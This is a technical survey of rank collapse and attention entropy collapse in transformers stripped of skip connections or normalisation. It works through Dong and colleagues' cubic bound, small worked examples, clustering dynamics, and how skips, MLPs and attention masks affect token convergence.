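# Transformers without skip connections or normalisation: rank collapse and degenerate attention

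## The parts of a transformer block and what it means to remove them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words in a language model or patches of an image in a vision model. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the architecture in 2017. It is a stack of similar blocks, each with two main operations. Attention lets the tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token separately. Each block supports these operations with skip connections, which add an operation's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size.

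Transformers without skip connections or normalisation are hard to train, and researchers usually blame attention. Stacked attention layers tend to make all the tokens alike, which is called rank collapse. Attention can also narrow until each token attends almost entirely to a single token, which is called entropy collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) treats these as the two main ways transformer training fails. How much of the difficulty they explain depends partly on which parts an experiment removed, and this is easy to misread in the literature.

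### One block, written out

Write the $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns. In GPT-2 small, a language model that many of the experiments use, $d$ is 768 and the stack has 12 blocks. An attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned weight matrices to get queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$, and then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(X) = AV,$$

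where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ scores how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. The softmax works row by row: it replaces each score $s_j$ with $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so every row of $A$ holds positive weights that sum to one. Token $i$'s output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors. Models that predict the next token add a causal mask, which zeroes every weight on a later token.

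A block runs $h$ heads side by side, each with its own weights, and mixes their outputs with one more matrix: $\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{Attn}_1(X), \ldots, \mathrm{Attn}_h(X))\,W^O$. The MLP is $\mathrm{MLP}(X) = \phi(XW^U)W^D$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU or GELU that acts on each entry. As for normalisation, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Put together, the block is

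$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{norm}(X)), \qquad X' = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Y)).$$

This arrangement is called Pre-LN because normalisation comes before each operation. The 2017 design, Post-LN, normalises after the addition. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) puts a weight on each path, giving $\alpha X + \beta\,\mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the standard block, and setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the skip connection.

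Only the attention term moves information between tokens. The MLP and the normalisation each apply the same function to every row of $X$ separately.

### Why anyone takes parts out

Researchers remove these parts partly to learn what they do. He and colleagues wanted to test whether skip connections work by improving signal propagation, meaning the way the sizes of token vectors and the similarities between them change from layer to layer. If a network without skips trains once its signal propagation is good, that supports the explanation. Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, also object to skips, arguing that a deep model behaves like a shallower one when skips keep feeding features from early layers into later ones. He and Hofmann (2024), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, wanted a simpler architecture. They concede that theory alone would not have led them to it,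 since signal propagation theory describes a network only at initialisation.

A more practical reason to remove parts of the block comes from running models on encrypted data, where a server computes on a user's text without being able to read it. Every nonlinear operation then needs several rounds of cryptographic exchange. Jha and Reagen (2024) report in *AERO* that GPT-2 small takes 8.2 minutes and 25.3 gigabytes of communication to produce one token from a 128-token input. They removed normalisation and the MLP's nonlinear function, leaving softmax as the only nonlinear operation. They developed the approach further in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025).

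These softmax-only models keep their skip connections. Both papers include the skips in the equations for the block but omit them from the shorthand in their lists of configurations. The failures that Jha and Reagen report therefore do not show what happens when the skip connections are also removed.

Another reason to remove skip connections is to make activations easier to store in few bits. Storing them in eight bits or fewer means rounding them to a coarse grid, and a few very large entries widen the grid's spacing so much that ordinary entries lose detail. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, found that skip connections encourage such outliers during training. Their models without skips lost less accuracy to rounding but performed slightly worse at full precision.

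Finally, a model with fewer parts is easier to reason about. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) points out that without normalisation, one can apply any invertible change of coordinates to the token vectors throughout the network and adjust the weights to match, without changing the model's function. Normalisation breaks that symmetry. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), which asks whether attention needs separate query weights, also proves a main theorem for transformers without normalisation.

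### Which parts are gone

Six architectures recur in this literature, counting the standard one. The last column gives one block of each.

| Architecture | Skips | Normalisation | MLP | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Pre-LN) | yes | yes | nonlinear | $Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$; $X' = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Y))$ |
| Pure attention network | no | no, in the basic form | none | $X' = \mathrm{MHA}(X)$ |
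| Skipless transformer | no | usually | usually, nonlinear | $Y = \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$; $X' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Y))$ |
| Vanilla transformer | no | no | nonlinear | $Y = \mathrm{MHA}(X)$; $X' = \mathrm{MLP}(Y)$ |
| Normalisation-free transformer | yes | no | nonlinear | $Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(X)$; $X' = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(Y)$ |
| Softmax-only model | yes | no | linear | $Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(X)$; $X' = \beta Y + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} Y W$ |

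Jha and Reagen stabilised the softmax-only block with two learned scaling factors per layer, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without its nonlinear function, the MLP only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If both skips were also deleted, the block would become $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathrm{MHA}(X)W$, and $W$ would merge with the output matrix $W^O$. This would leave a pure attention network, so the two rows of the table differ only in their skip connections. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved rank collapse for pure attention networks in *Attention is not all you need*.

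In this report, as in He and colleagues' work, a "vanilla" transformer has neither skip connections nor normalisation, although Dong and colleagues use the term for the ordinary 2017 transformer. Removing both components causes problems with the size of the activations as well as their similarity across tokens. In an idealised calculation, Ji and colleagues show that without normalisation each block multiplies the variance of the activations by some $c < 1$ if there are no skips, and by $1 + c$ if there are. With $c = 0.5$, a stack of 24 blocks would shrink the variance about 17-million-fold without skips and increase it about 17,000-fold with them.

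Some cases are borderline. Each block has two skips, and *Always Skip Attention*, by Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, reports that vision transformers fail to train without the skip around attention but lose only some performance when other components lack theirs. One method that He and colleagues tried replaces $A$ with $\alpha I + \beta A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This puts an identity path inside the attention operation, and they acknowledge that the result "isn't strictly 'skipless'". *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) drops both skips and normalisation but also replaces softmax attention, so its success is little evidence about whether softmax attention can work without them.

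"Removing" a part can refer to several procedures. Dong and colleagues switched off the skips in language models such as BERT after training and found that the tokens converged. They caution that the MLPs then receive inputs unlike those they trained on, so the test may understate what MLPs can do in a network trained without skips from the start. Other researchers train without the part from scratch, and some remove it gradually during fine-tuning, which has worked for the normalisation layers of GPT-2. Skips are harder to replace. According to *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?*, an MLP without a skip can almost never reproduce an MLP of the same width with one, so a trained skipless block computes a different function.

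### Three measurements

**Distance from identical rows.** Dong and colleagues find the matrix closest to $X$ whose rows are all the same vector, and subtract it:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top, \qquad x = \arg\min_x \lVert X - \mathbf{1}x^\top \rVert,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Under the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) the best $x$ is the mean token. Dong and colleagues use a less familiar norm that suits their proof, $\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_1 \lVert X\rVert_\infty}$, built from the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values. Dividing $\lVert\mathrm{res}(X)\rVert$ by $\lVert X\rVert$ gives the relative distance. The division matters because without normalisation all the vectors may shrink towards zero, and the differences between them shrink too, even if the tokens still point in quite different directions.

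**Mean cosine similarity** is the average of $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle / (\lVert x_i\rVert \lVert x_j\rVert)$ over all pairs of tokens. It equals 1 when all tokens point in the same direction. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) use a similar measure that takes expectations over random weights in the numerator and denominator, and they note that pointing in the same direction is a weaker condition than being identical. For example, the tokens $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$ have a mean cosine similarity of 1, but their relative distance from identical rows is 0.38 in the Frobenius norm. Normalisation removes this difference by giving all three tokens the same length.

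Token representations can partially collapse even when their average cosine similarity is moderate. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in trained GPT-2 and vision transformers, some groups of tokens have a mutual cosine similarity of 1 while others remain distinct.

**Attention entropy.** This one describes the attention weights, and says nothing directly about the tokens. For row $i$ of the attention matrix, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, define

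$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}\log A_{ij},$$

and average over rows. The entropy is $\log T$ when a token attends equally to all $T$ tokens, and zero when it puts all its weight on one, a pattern called one-hot. Entropy collapse is the approach to zero. Jha and Reagen call the opposite problem, too many heads stuck near the maximum, entropic overload. Under a causal mask token $i$ can see only $i$ tokens, so its ceiling is $\log i$. For a 128-token sequence, that caps the average at about 3.88, well short of $\log 128 \approx 4.85$.

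### Three tokens and four attention matrices

This example has three tokens, $(4,0,0)$, $(0,4,0)$ and $(0,0,4)$, and one attention head with no skip connection, mask or MLP. The value and output weights multiply to the identity, so the new tokens are $AX$. The tokens start with a mean cosine of 0 and a relative distance of 0.82 in the Frobenius norm.

| Attention matrix | New tokens | Relative distance | Mean cosine | Entropy | Rank of $A$ |
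|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every weight 1/3 | $(\tfrac43,\tfrac43,\tfrac43)$, three times | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Every row one-hot on token 1 | $(4,0,0)$, three times | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity: each token attends to itself | unchanged | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed: 1/2 on itself, 1/4 on each other token | $(2,1,1)$, $(1,2,1)$, $(1,1,2)$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 3 |

Uniform attention has the highest possible entropy, and attention in which every token attends to the same one has zero entropy, but both make the tokens identical in a single step. The identity matrix also has zero entropy, yet it leaves the tokens as distinct as before because it passes no information between them. A network whose attention matrices were all the identity therefore could not use context. The identity is also hard to reach because, as He and colleagues point out, the softmax must saturate to produce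 it, and gradients then no longer reach the query and key weights.

So entropy alone does not determine what happens to the tokens. Zhai and colleagues distinguish entropy collapse from rank collapse by saying that the attention matrix remains high rank in entropy collapse. The second matrix, which has zero entropy and rank 1, shows that this is not a general rule, so the rank has to be checked in each case.

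The rank of $A$ is distinct from the rank of $X$, and Dong and colleagues say explicitly that their result concerns the network's output. If an attention matrix has rank 1, its rows must be identical because each sums to one, so the rows of $AX$ are identical too. But tokens can also become nearly identical when $A$ has full rank. The mixed matrix, for example, has full rank but cuts every difference between tokens to a quarter of its previous size, and after a second application the mean cosine is already 0.99.

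That factor of a quarter is the second-largest eigenvalue of the mixed matrix. The largest is always 1 when the weights in each row sum to 1. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also finds a gap between the top two eigenvalues in randomly initialised softmax attention, and identifies it as a cause of rank collapse.

Exact collapse is also permanent. If every row of $X$ is the same vector, averaging the rows with any attention matrix $A$ returns that vector. The MLP and normalisation apply the same function to every row, so the rows stay identical, and a skip connection only adds identical rows to identical rows. A skip connection therefore has to act before the tokens have merged. In a pure attention network it would have few layers in which to do so, since Dong and colleagues proved that, under a bound on the weights, the tokens converge much faster than repeated averaging with a fixed matrix would suggest.

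## How stacked attention makes all tokens alike

Dong and colleagues proved that tokens converge very quickly. This happens because similar tokens produce similar attention weights, so each layer's averaging makes the next layer's averaging more thorough.

### The output as a sum of paths

Start with a network that has only attention layers. Head $h$ contributes $A_h X W_h$ to its layer's output, where $W_h$ is the head's value matrix multiplied by its share of the output matrix. (Biases on the values and outputs add the same vector to every token, so they don't affect the differences between tokens.) The layer sums these contributions over its $H$ heads. Feeding the sum into a second layer gives

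$$X^{(2)} = \sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} A^{(2)}_{h_2}A^{(1)}_{h_1}\, X\, W^{(1)}_{h_1}W^{(2)}_{h_2}.$$

After $L$ layers of $H$ heads, there is one term for each way of picking one head per layer, or $H^L$ in total. Dong and colleagues call each term a path. A pure attention network with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about nine trillion paths.

In each term, the attention matrices multiply $X$ on the left and mix the tokens, while the weight matrices multiply it on the right and act on each token separately. The attention weights in each row sum to one, so every attention matrix is row-stochastic, and a product of row-stochastic matrices is also row-stochastic. Each path therefore takes weighted averages of the original tokens and then applies the same matrix to each average. If the averages on every path become identical across tokens, so does the sum of the paths'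 outputs, however many paths there are.

The paths depend on each other because the second layer computes its attention weights from the first layer's whole output, including the output of heads that are not on the path. Dong and colleagues therefore prove their multi-head bound by bounding the output of a whole layer and applying that bound repeatedly, rather than path by path.

The decomposition is more useful with skip connections, because a path can then also skip any layer. $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ attention layers. A model with six layers and two heads per layer has 729 paths, of which only 64 go through all six layers and one skips them all.

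### Why the differences shrink cubically

Write the input as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $x$ is the row that all tokens share and the remainder $R = \mathrm{res}(X)$ holds whatever distinguishes them. With $W_{QK} = W^Q(W^K)^\top$, the attention scores before scaling are

$$XW_{QK}X^\top = (x^\top W_{QK}x)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + RW_{QK}x\,\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}\,x^\top W_{QK}R^\top + RW_{QK}R^\top.$$

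The first term is the same for every score, and the second is the same for all of a given token's scores. Neither changes the attention weights, because adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

The term $\mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}R^\top$ does affect the weights, but in the same way for every token: some tokens attract more attention from everybody. Only $RW_{QK}R^\top$ can make two tokens attend differently, and it contains $R$ twice. The attention matrix is therefore

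$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{1}r^\top + E), \qquad E = \frac{RW_{QK}R^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $r$ collects the scores that all tokens have in common.

If $E$ were zero, every row of $A$ would be the same list of weights $q^\top$, and the tokens would merge in one step. If $E$ is small, $A$ differs from $\mathbf{1}q^\top$ by an amount roughly proportional to $E$, and hence to the square of $R$. The new tokens, before the value weights, are

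$$AX = \mathbf{1}x^\top + \mathbf{1}q^\top R + (A - \mathbf{1}q^\top)R.$$

The first two terms are identical for all tokens, so the tokens differ only through $(A - \mathbf{1}q^\top)R$. The factor $A - \mathbf{1}q^\top$ is quadratic in $R$, which makes the product cubic. Halving the differences between the incoming tokens therefore cuts the differences between the outgoing ones to about an eighth.

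A fixed averaging matrix has a weaker effect. The mixed matrix in the three-token example cuts every difference to a quarter each time it is applied, however far apart the tokens start. This is a linear rate, which makes the differences shrink exponentially with depth, whereas a cubic rate makes them shrink doubly exponentially.

For a single head, the exact statement in Dong and colleagues' proof is

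$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(\mathrm{Attn}(X))\rVert \le \frac{4\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_1\,\lVert W^V\rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;\lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^3,$$

where the norms without a subscript are their composite norm. One step of the proof replaces $e^z$ with $1+2z$, which is an upper bound only for $z$ between zero and about 1.26. Strictly, then, the argument needs the entries of $E$ to be small.

The composite norm violates the triangle inequality, but the cubic rate doesn't depend on using that norm. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) obtains doubly exponential decay with the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm, for attention matrices whose rows and columns all sum to one. The decay is again this fast because the network computes the attention matrix from the same tokens it then averages.

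### What the bound guarantees

Suppose $\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_1\lVert W^V\rVert \le b$ in every layer. Applying the one-layer bound $L$ times gives the single-head theorem:

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{(L)})\rVert \le \left(\frac{4b}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}.$$

With $H$ heads per layer, each satisfying the same limit with $W_h$ in place of $W^V$, it becomes

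$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{(L)})\rVert \le \left(\frac{4bH}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}.$$

Both formulas are the recursion $r \to c\,r^3$ written out, where $r$ is the size of the remainder and $c$ is the fraction in brackets. With $c = 1$, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.125, then 0.00195, then $7.5\times10^{-9}$, but if it starts at 2 it rises to 8, then 512, then 134 million.

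Tokens can move closer together even when the bound rises, as a very small network shows. It has two tokens, at $r$ and $-r$ on a number line, and a single head whose weights all equal 1. One layer moves the tokens to $\pm r\tanh(r^2)$, which is never further from zero than $r^3$. The recursion with $c=1$ is therefore a valid bound for this network and can be compared directly with the tokens' actual positions.

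| Layer | Fixed matrix, a quarter per layer | Bound from 0.5 | Two-token network from 0.5 | Bound from 2 | Two-token network from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 8 | 1.9987 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.00195 | 0.00184 | 512 | 1.9973 |
| 3 | 0.0078 | $7.5\times10^{-9}$ | $6.2\times10^{-9}$ | $1.3\times10^{8}$ | 1.9959 |

The bound is nearly exact when the starting distance is 0.5. At a starting distance of 2 it is useless, and the tokens hardly move because each one puts more than 99.9% of its attention on itself. They still converge, but the distance takes over a hundred layers to fall from 2 to 1.

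The theorem therefore guarantees collapse only when $c\,r^2 < 1$, which requires small weights or tokens that are already similar. Dong and colleagues express the condition as $4bH < \sqrt{d_k}$, which makes $c$ less than 1, and for the single-head case they add that the input must have a small remainder. Without that requirement, the bound can grow even when $c < 1$. With $c = 1/4$ and $r = 3$, for example, it rises to 6.75. To illustrate the cubic rate, they describe a fall from 1000 to 1, which they expect to take two or three layers instead of roughly a dozen. The theorem would apply to a remainder of 1000 only if $c$ were below one in a million.

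Ordinary networks are far outside the guaranteed region. As a rough estimate, $c\,r^2$ exceeds a million for one layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an input of 128 unrelated tokens whose entries have unit variance. Yet the attention scores in that layer vary by only about 0.3, so each token averages over all the others almost evenly, and the tokens become much more alike. Dong and colleagues likewise call the condition "rather pessimistic" and report collapse well beyond it. The proof identifies a mechanism and shows how fast it can work, but it doesn't establish whether a given transformer will collapse.

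### Tests on language models and small tasks

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues ran the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. After every layer, they measured the output's relative distance from a matrix with identical rows. Computing the exact rank would not reveal the collapse, because the output has full rank with probability one at any finite depth, as Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lambda-Skip Connections*. With the skip connections disabled, the distance fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, and keeping the MLPs made no visible difference.

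The trained MLPs then receive inputs unlike those in training, so Dong and colleagues expect collapse to be slower in a retrained model. They also took the measurements before training, when this objection is weaker because an untrained MLP has not adapted to any particular input.

A second test was meant to separate collapse from the difficulty of training a deep network. It used a one-layer transformer trained on two points moving counter-clockwise along opposite arcs of a circle of radius 0.3, with 1,000 positions on each arc. Given the true positions of both points, the model learned to predict their next positions with almost no error. The test then ran the model repeatedly on its own predictions, which is equivalent to running a deep network whose layers share the same weights.

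Without a skip connection or an MLP, the two predicted paths converged to the same point when the model's hidden dimension was 32. At a dimension of 128 the convergence was hardly visible, as expected if larger models start with larger weights and so a larger $c$. Adding either a skip connection or an MLP stopped the convergence or drastically slowed it. Training involved only one layer, so poor gradients in a deep stack can't explain the collapse. The task has just two tokens, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for its speed in a language model.

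*Path length.* For the last test they trained six-layer transformers, skips included, on three tasks:

- Memorising random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences, with two heads per layer and a hidden dimension of 250.
- Sorting eight letters drawn from an alphabet of ten, with two heads and a dimension of 48.
- Deciding which of ten points in a plane lie on their convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing them all), with three heads and a dimension of 84.

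After training, they sampled paths of a given length and made predictions from the normalised sum of only those paths' outputs. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on convex hulls. Longer paths did little better than guessing, although the contrast was weaker for convex hulls. The path that skips every layer was also useless, probably because it gets no information from other tokens.

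Dong and colleagues conclude that a transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths" and behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. The result is consistent with collapse along long paths, but it doesn't quite establish that the full model relies on short ones, because training never required a long path to predict anything by itself. A long path could supply corrections that are useful only when added to the output of other paths. A more direct test would be to delete the long paths and measure how much accuracy the full model loses.

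*Force without transmission* (2026) reports that transformers with 9 to 11 million parameters collapsed when their skip connections were weakened rather than removed. With the skip at full strength, neither gradually increasing weight decay nor starting from larger weights caused collapse, and a burst of high learning rate lowered the rank without producing the same failure. Strengthening the weakened skip restored the rank, but only at a strength well above the one at which collapse had occurred, and the loss did not return to that of a healthy network. The comparison suggests that the weakened skip connection, rather than disturbed training in general, caused the collapse, though the models were small and trained on one stream of data.

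### With small weights, depth adds little

Without skip connections, small weights lead to identical tokens. Skip connections fix this in a narrow sense. If all the value weights are zero, each token passes through unchanged, but the attention layers then contribute nothing.

A later theorem makes this precise for stacks of attention layers with skip connections. If every query, key and value matrix has norm at most $\eta$, some one-layer network gives nearly the same output, with an error proportional to $\eta$ and to the size of the input. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) summarises the result as showing that only large weights, together with skips, can prevent the "perils of rank collapse". This wording can mislead, because the theorem describes a collapse in the effective number of layers, and the tokens need not become alike.

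Let the size of a matrix be its largest row sum of absolute values. Averaging can't increase this size, so one head's output is at most $\eta$ times the size of its input, and a layer of $H$ heads changes its input by at most a fraction $H\eta$. Over $L$ layers, the total change is at most a fraction $(1+H\eta)^L - 1$ of the original input's size. For 12 layers of 12 heads and $\eta = 0.001$, this is about 15%, so removing every attention layer would change the output by at most about 15% of the input's size.

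The theorem holds only under a severe condition, that either $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/(HL)$ or the inputs are exponentially small in the number of layers. A value matrix for one GPT-2 head with entries of around 0.02 has row sums of about 1, a thousand times larger than in the example. So the theorem doesn't imply that depth is wasted in trained transformers, but it weakens the common reading of Dong and colleagues' work, that adding skip connections is enough to make a deep attention network expressive.

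### Tokens as particles that cluster

Mathematicians have also studied what attention does to tokens over very many layers by treating the tokens as particles that attract each other. With a skip connection, each layer nudges token $x_i$ by its attention output. If the nudges are small, the layer number behaves like time $t$, and the tokens follow a differential equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,V x_j,$$

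where $V$ is the value matrix. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, analysed this equation with a single head, the same weights in every layer, and no MLP or normalisation. Skips are built into the model, so it describes a different architecture from Dong and colleagues' theorem.

The outcome depends on $V$. If $V = I$, the tokens grow without limit. After rescaling to remove this growth, they gather at the corners of a convex polytope for almost all starting positions, usually with far fewer corners than tokens. If $V$ has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, they approach at most three parallel hyperplanes, under a further condition on the queries and keys. If $V = -I$, they all shrink to zero. The paper explicitly contrasts its finding that several clusters can survive with skip connections with Dong and colleagues'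 finding that all tokens become alike without them.

Several clusters remain here partly because the model has no normalisation. As the tokens grow, so do their attention scores, and each token ends up attending only to a few leaders. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues add an idealised normalisation that keeps every token on the unit sphere, and they set the query, key and value matrices to the identity. In three or more dimensions, the tokens then converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens also cluster under a causal mask. A single cluster can also form without normalisation. In *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025), each step averages a token with its attention output, which also stops the tokens from growing, and for small enough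 steps all the tokens converge to one point.

Skips alone do not rule out collapse in these models, but they make it much slower. Suppose the tokens are nearly equal, so that token $i$ is $x + R_i$ for a small $R_i$. Attention returns almost the same vector $x$ for all of them. Without a skip, the remaining differences are cubic in the original ones. With a skip, token $i$ becomes about $2x + R_i$, and rescaling it to its old length only halves its difference from the others, which is again a linear rate. If the network never rescales the running sum, as in Pre-LN, then after $k$ layers token $i$ is roughly $kx + R_i$ and the relative differences fall only as $1/k$. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, derives matching rates for tokens that start at equal angles to each other, with one minus their cosine similarity falling as $e^{-2t}$ under Post-LN and as $1/t^2$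 under Pre-LN.

The tokens can also stay in separate groups for a very long time before they all merge. Let $\kappa$ be a factor that multiplies the attention scores, so that a larger $\kappa$ means sharper attention. Rigollet explains that if the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts to a tight cluster within a time proportional to $\kappa$, but the clusters then stay apart for a time exponential in $\kappa$. After that they merge pair by pair. For a transformer with a few dozen layers, the clustered phase may be more relevant than the limit in which all tokens have merged.

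Geshkovski and colleagues found some evidence of this in a trained ALBERT model. They ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it and plotted the inner products between all pairs of tokens at successive layers. More and more of these inner products approached 1 by the 24th and last layer. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes, so they could keep applying the layer, and the clustering was stronger still at 48 layers. The test used a single prompt and a model chosen because it resembles the equations. Most transformers have different weights in each layer, several heads and an MLP, and the single-point theorem does not cover any of these features.

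Even in the idealised setting, tokens may converge to a single point partly because the number of tokens is held fixed. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) lets the number of tokens and the dimension grow together, and bars tokens from attending to themselves. It finds a large family of stable arrangements, ranging from a few big clusters with diffuse attention to many tiny ones with concentrated attention.

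## What skip connections, MLPs, masks and normalisation do against collapse

The pure attention theorem leaves out most of a transformer block. Adding the parts back one at a time shows which keep tokens apart and which only slow their convergence. No single part guarantees distinct tokens, and the order and relative scale of the parts also matter.

### Skip connections

Skip connections add paths that bypass some or all of the attention layers. There are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths of length $l$, so short paths are a tiny minority. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, 38% of the 23 trillion paths go through all 12 layers, and only 145 go through one layer or none. But if the long paths deliver nearly the same vector to every token, any differences between tokens must come from the short paths, including the path of length zero, which delivers the input unchanged.

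Dong and colleagues use that path to prove a lower bound. For any depth and any weight bound $b$, however small, infinitely many choices of weights give

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{(L)})\rVert \ge \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert.$$

A transformer with skip connections avoids rank collapse if the total contribution of its attention layers is orthogonal to the input, because that contribution then can't cancel the input preserved by the zero-length path. The simplest way to meet this condition is to set every value matrix to zero.

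This shows only that collapse is avoidable, since it doesn't cover the weights that random initialisation or training produces. It also concerns the absolute size of the differences, and tokens can become alike while that size grows. Take the three tokens and the mixed attention matrix from the earlier example, add a skip connection, and use the same attention matrix in every layer. Each layer doubles the mean token but multiplies the differences by only 1.25. After ten layers the differences are nine times as large as at the start, so the inequality holds, yet the relative distance from identical rows has fallen from 0.82 to 0.013. (Without the skip it would be about one in a million.)

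The upper bound that Dong and colleagues derive for networks with skips doesn't help either. They call it "vacuously large". For 12 layers of 12 heads, it allows the differences to grow by a factor of at least $10^{16}$.

Arangath Joseph and colleagues prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on choosing special weights. They multiply the skip by a strength $\lambda$, giving $\lambda X + AXW^V$, and then rescale each token to unit length. Let $S$ and $C$ be the largest Frobenius norms of any layer's value matrix and attention matrix. If the input tokens start far enough apart and

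$$\lambda^2 > a\,(SC + |\lambda|)^2,$$

then the squared distance from identical rows after $L$ layers is at least $a^L$ times its starting value. The condition forces $a$ below 1, so the guaranteed floor itself falls exponentially with depth. To guarantee that half the squared distance survives 12 layers, $\lambda$ would have to be about 34 times $SC$, and attention would then hardly affect the tokens.

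### MLPs

An MLP can't separate identical tokens, but it can stretch whatever differences remain. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no MLP in the network has a constant above $\Lambda$, the only change to Dong and colleagues' multi-head bound is that $4bH/\sqrt{d_k}$ becomes $4bH\Lambda/\sqrt{d_k}$. The recursion $r \to c\,r^3$ becomes $r \to c\Lambda r^3$, which is still cubic. The MLP only lowers the starting distance below which collapse is certain, from $1/\sqrt{c}$ to $1/\sqrt{c\Lambda}$. Because of the square root, an MLP that stretches differences a hundredfold lowers this threshold only tenfold. With $c=1$ and $\Lambda=4$, the threshold is 0.5. Starting from exactly 0.5, the bound stays at 0.5, but from 0.4 it falls to 0.256, then 0.067, then 0.0012.

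Even above the threshold, the tokens may converge if the MLP doesn't stretch the directions in which they differ. Dong and colleagues also point out that a larger Lipschitz constant makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input and can make optimisation harder by increasing the variance of the gradients.

An MLP appears to have little effect at initialisation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, measure token similarity as one minus the squared relative distance in the Frobenius norm. They calculate that a SwiGLU MLP, a gated type common in language models, lowers this similarity by at most about 0.011 per layer. Their formula implies that attention raises it by about 0.026 per layer in a Post-LN model with 2,048 tokens and a similarity of 0.5.

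### Attention masks

Dong and colleagues' proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption by treating the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ may attend to $j$. Suppose that at least one token can reach all the others by following arrows, and let the graph's radius $\rho$ be the smallest number of steps within which some token can reach them all.

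They assume that each token can attend to itself, that the query and key weights are bounded, and that products of the value matrices stay bounded. Then every permitted attention weight is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$, and after $t$ layers without normalisation

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{(t)})\rVert_F \le C\,(1-\varepsilon^{\rho})^{t/\rho}.$$

Under a causal mask, the first token reaches every other token in one step, so $\rho = 1$ and the tokens still collapse exponentially. If each token attends only to itself and the one before it, a 128-token sequence has $\rho = 127$. The bound then hardly falls, even with $\varepsilon$ at its maximum of 1/2.

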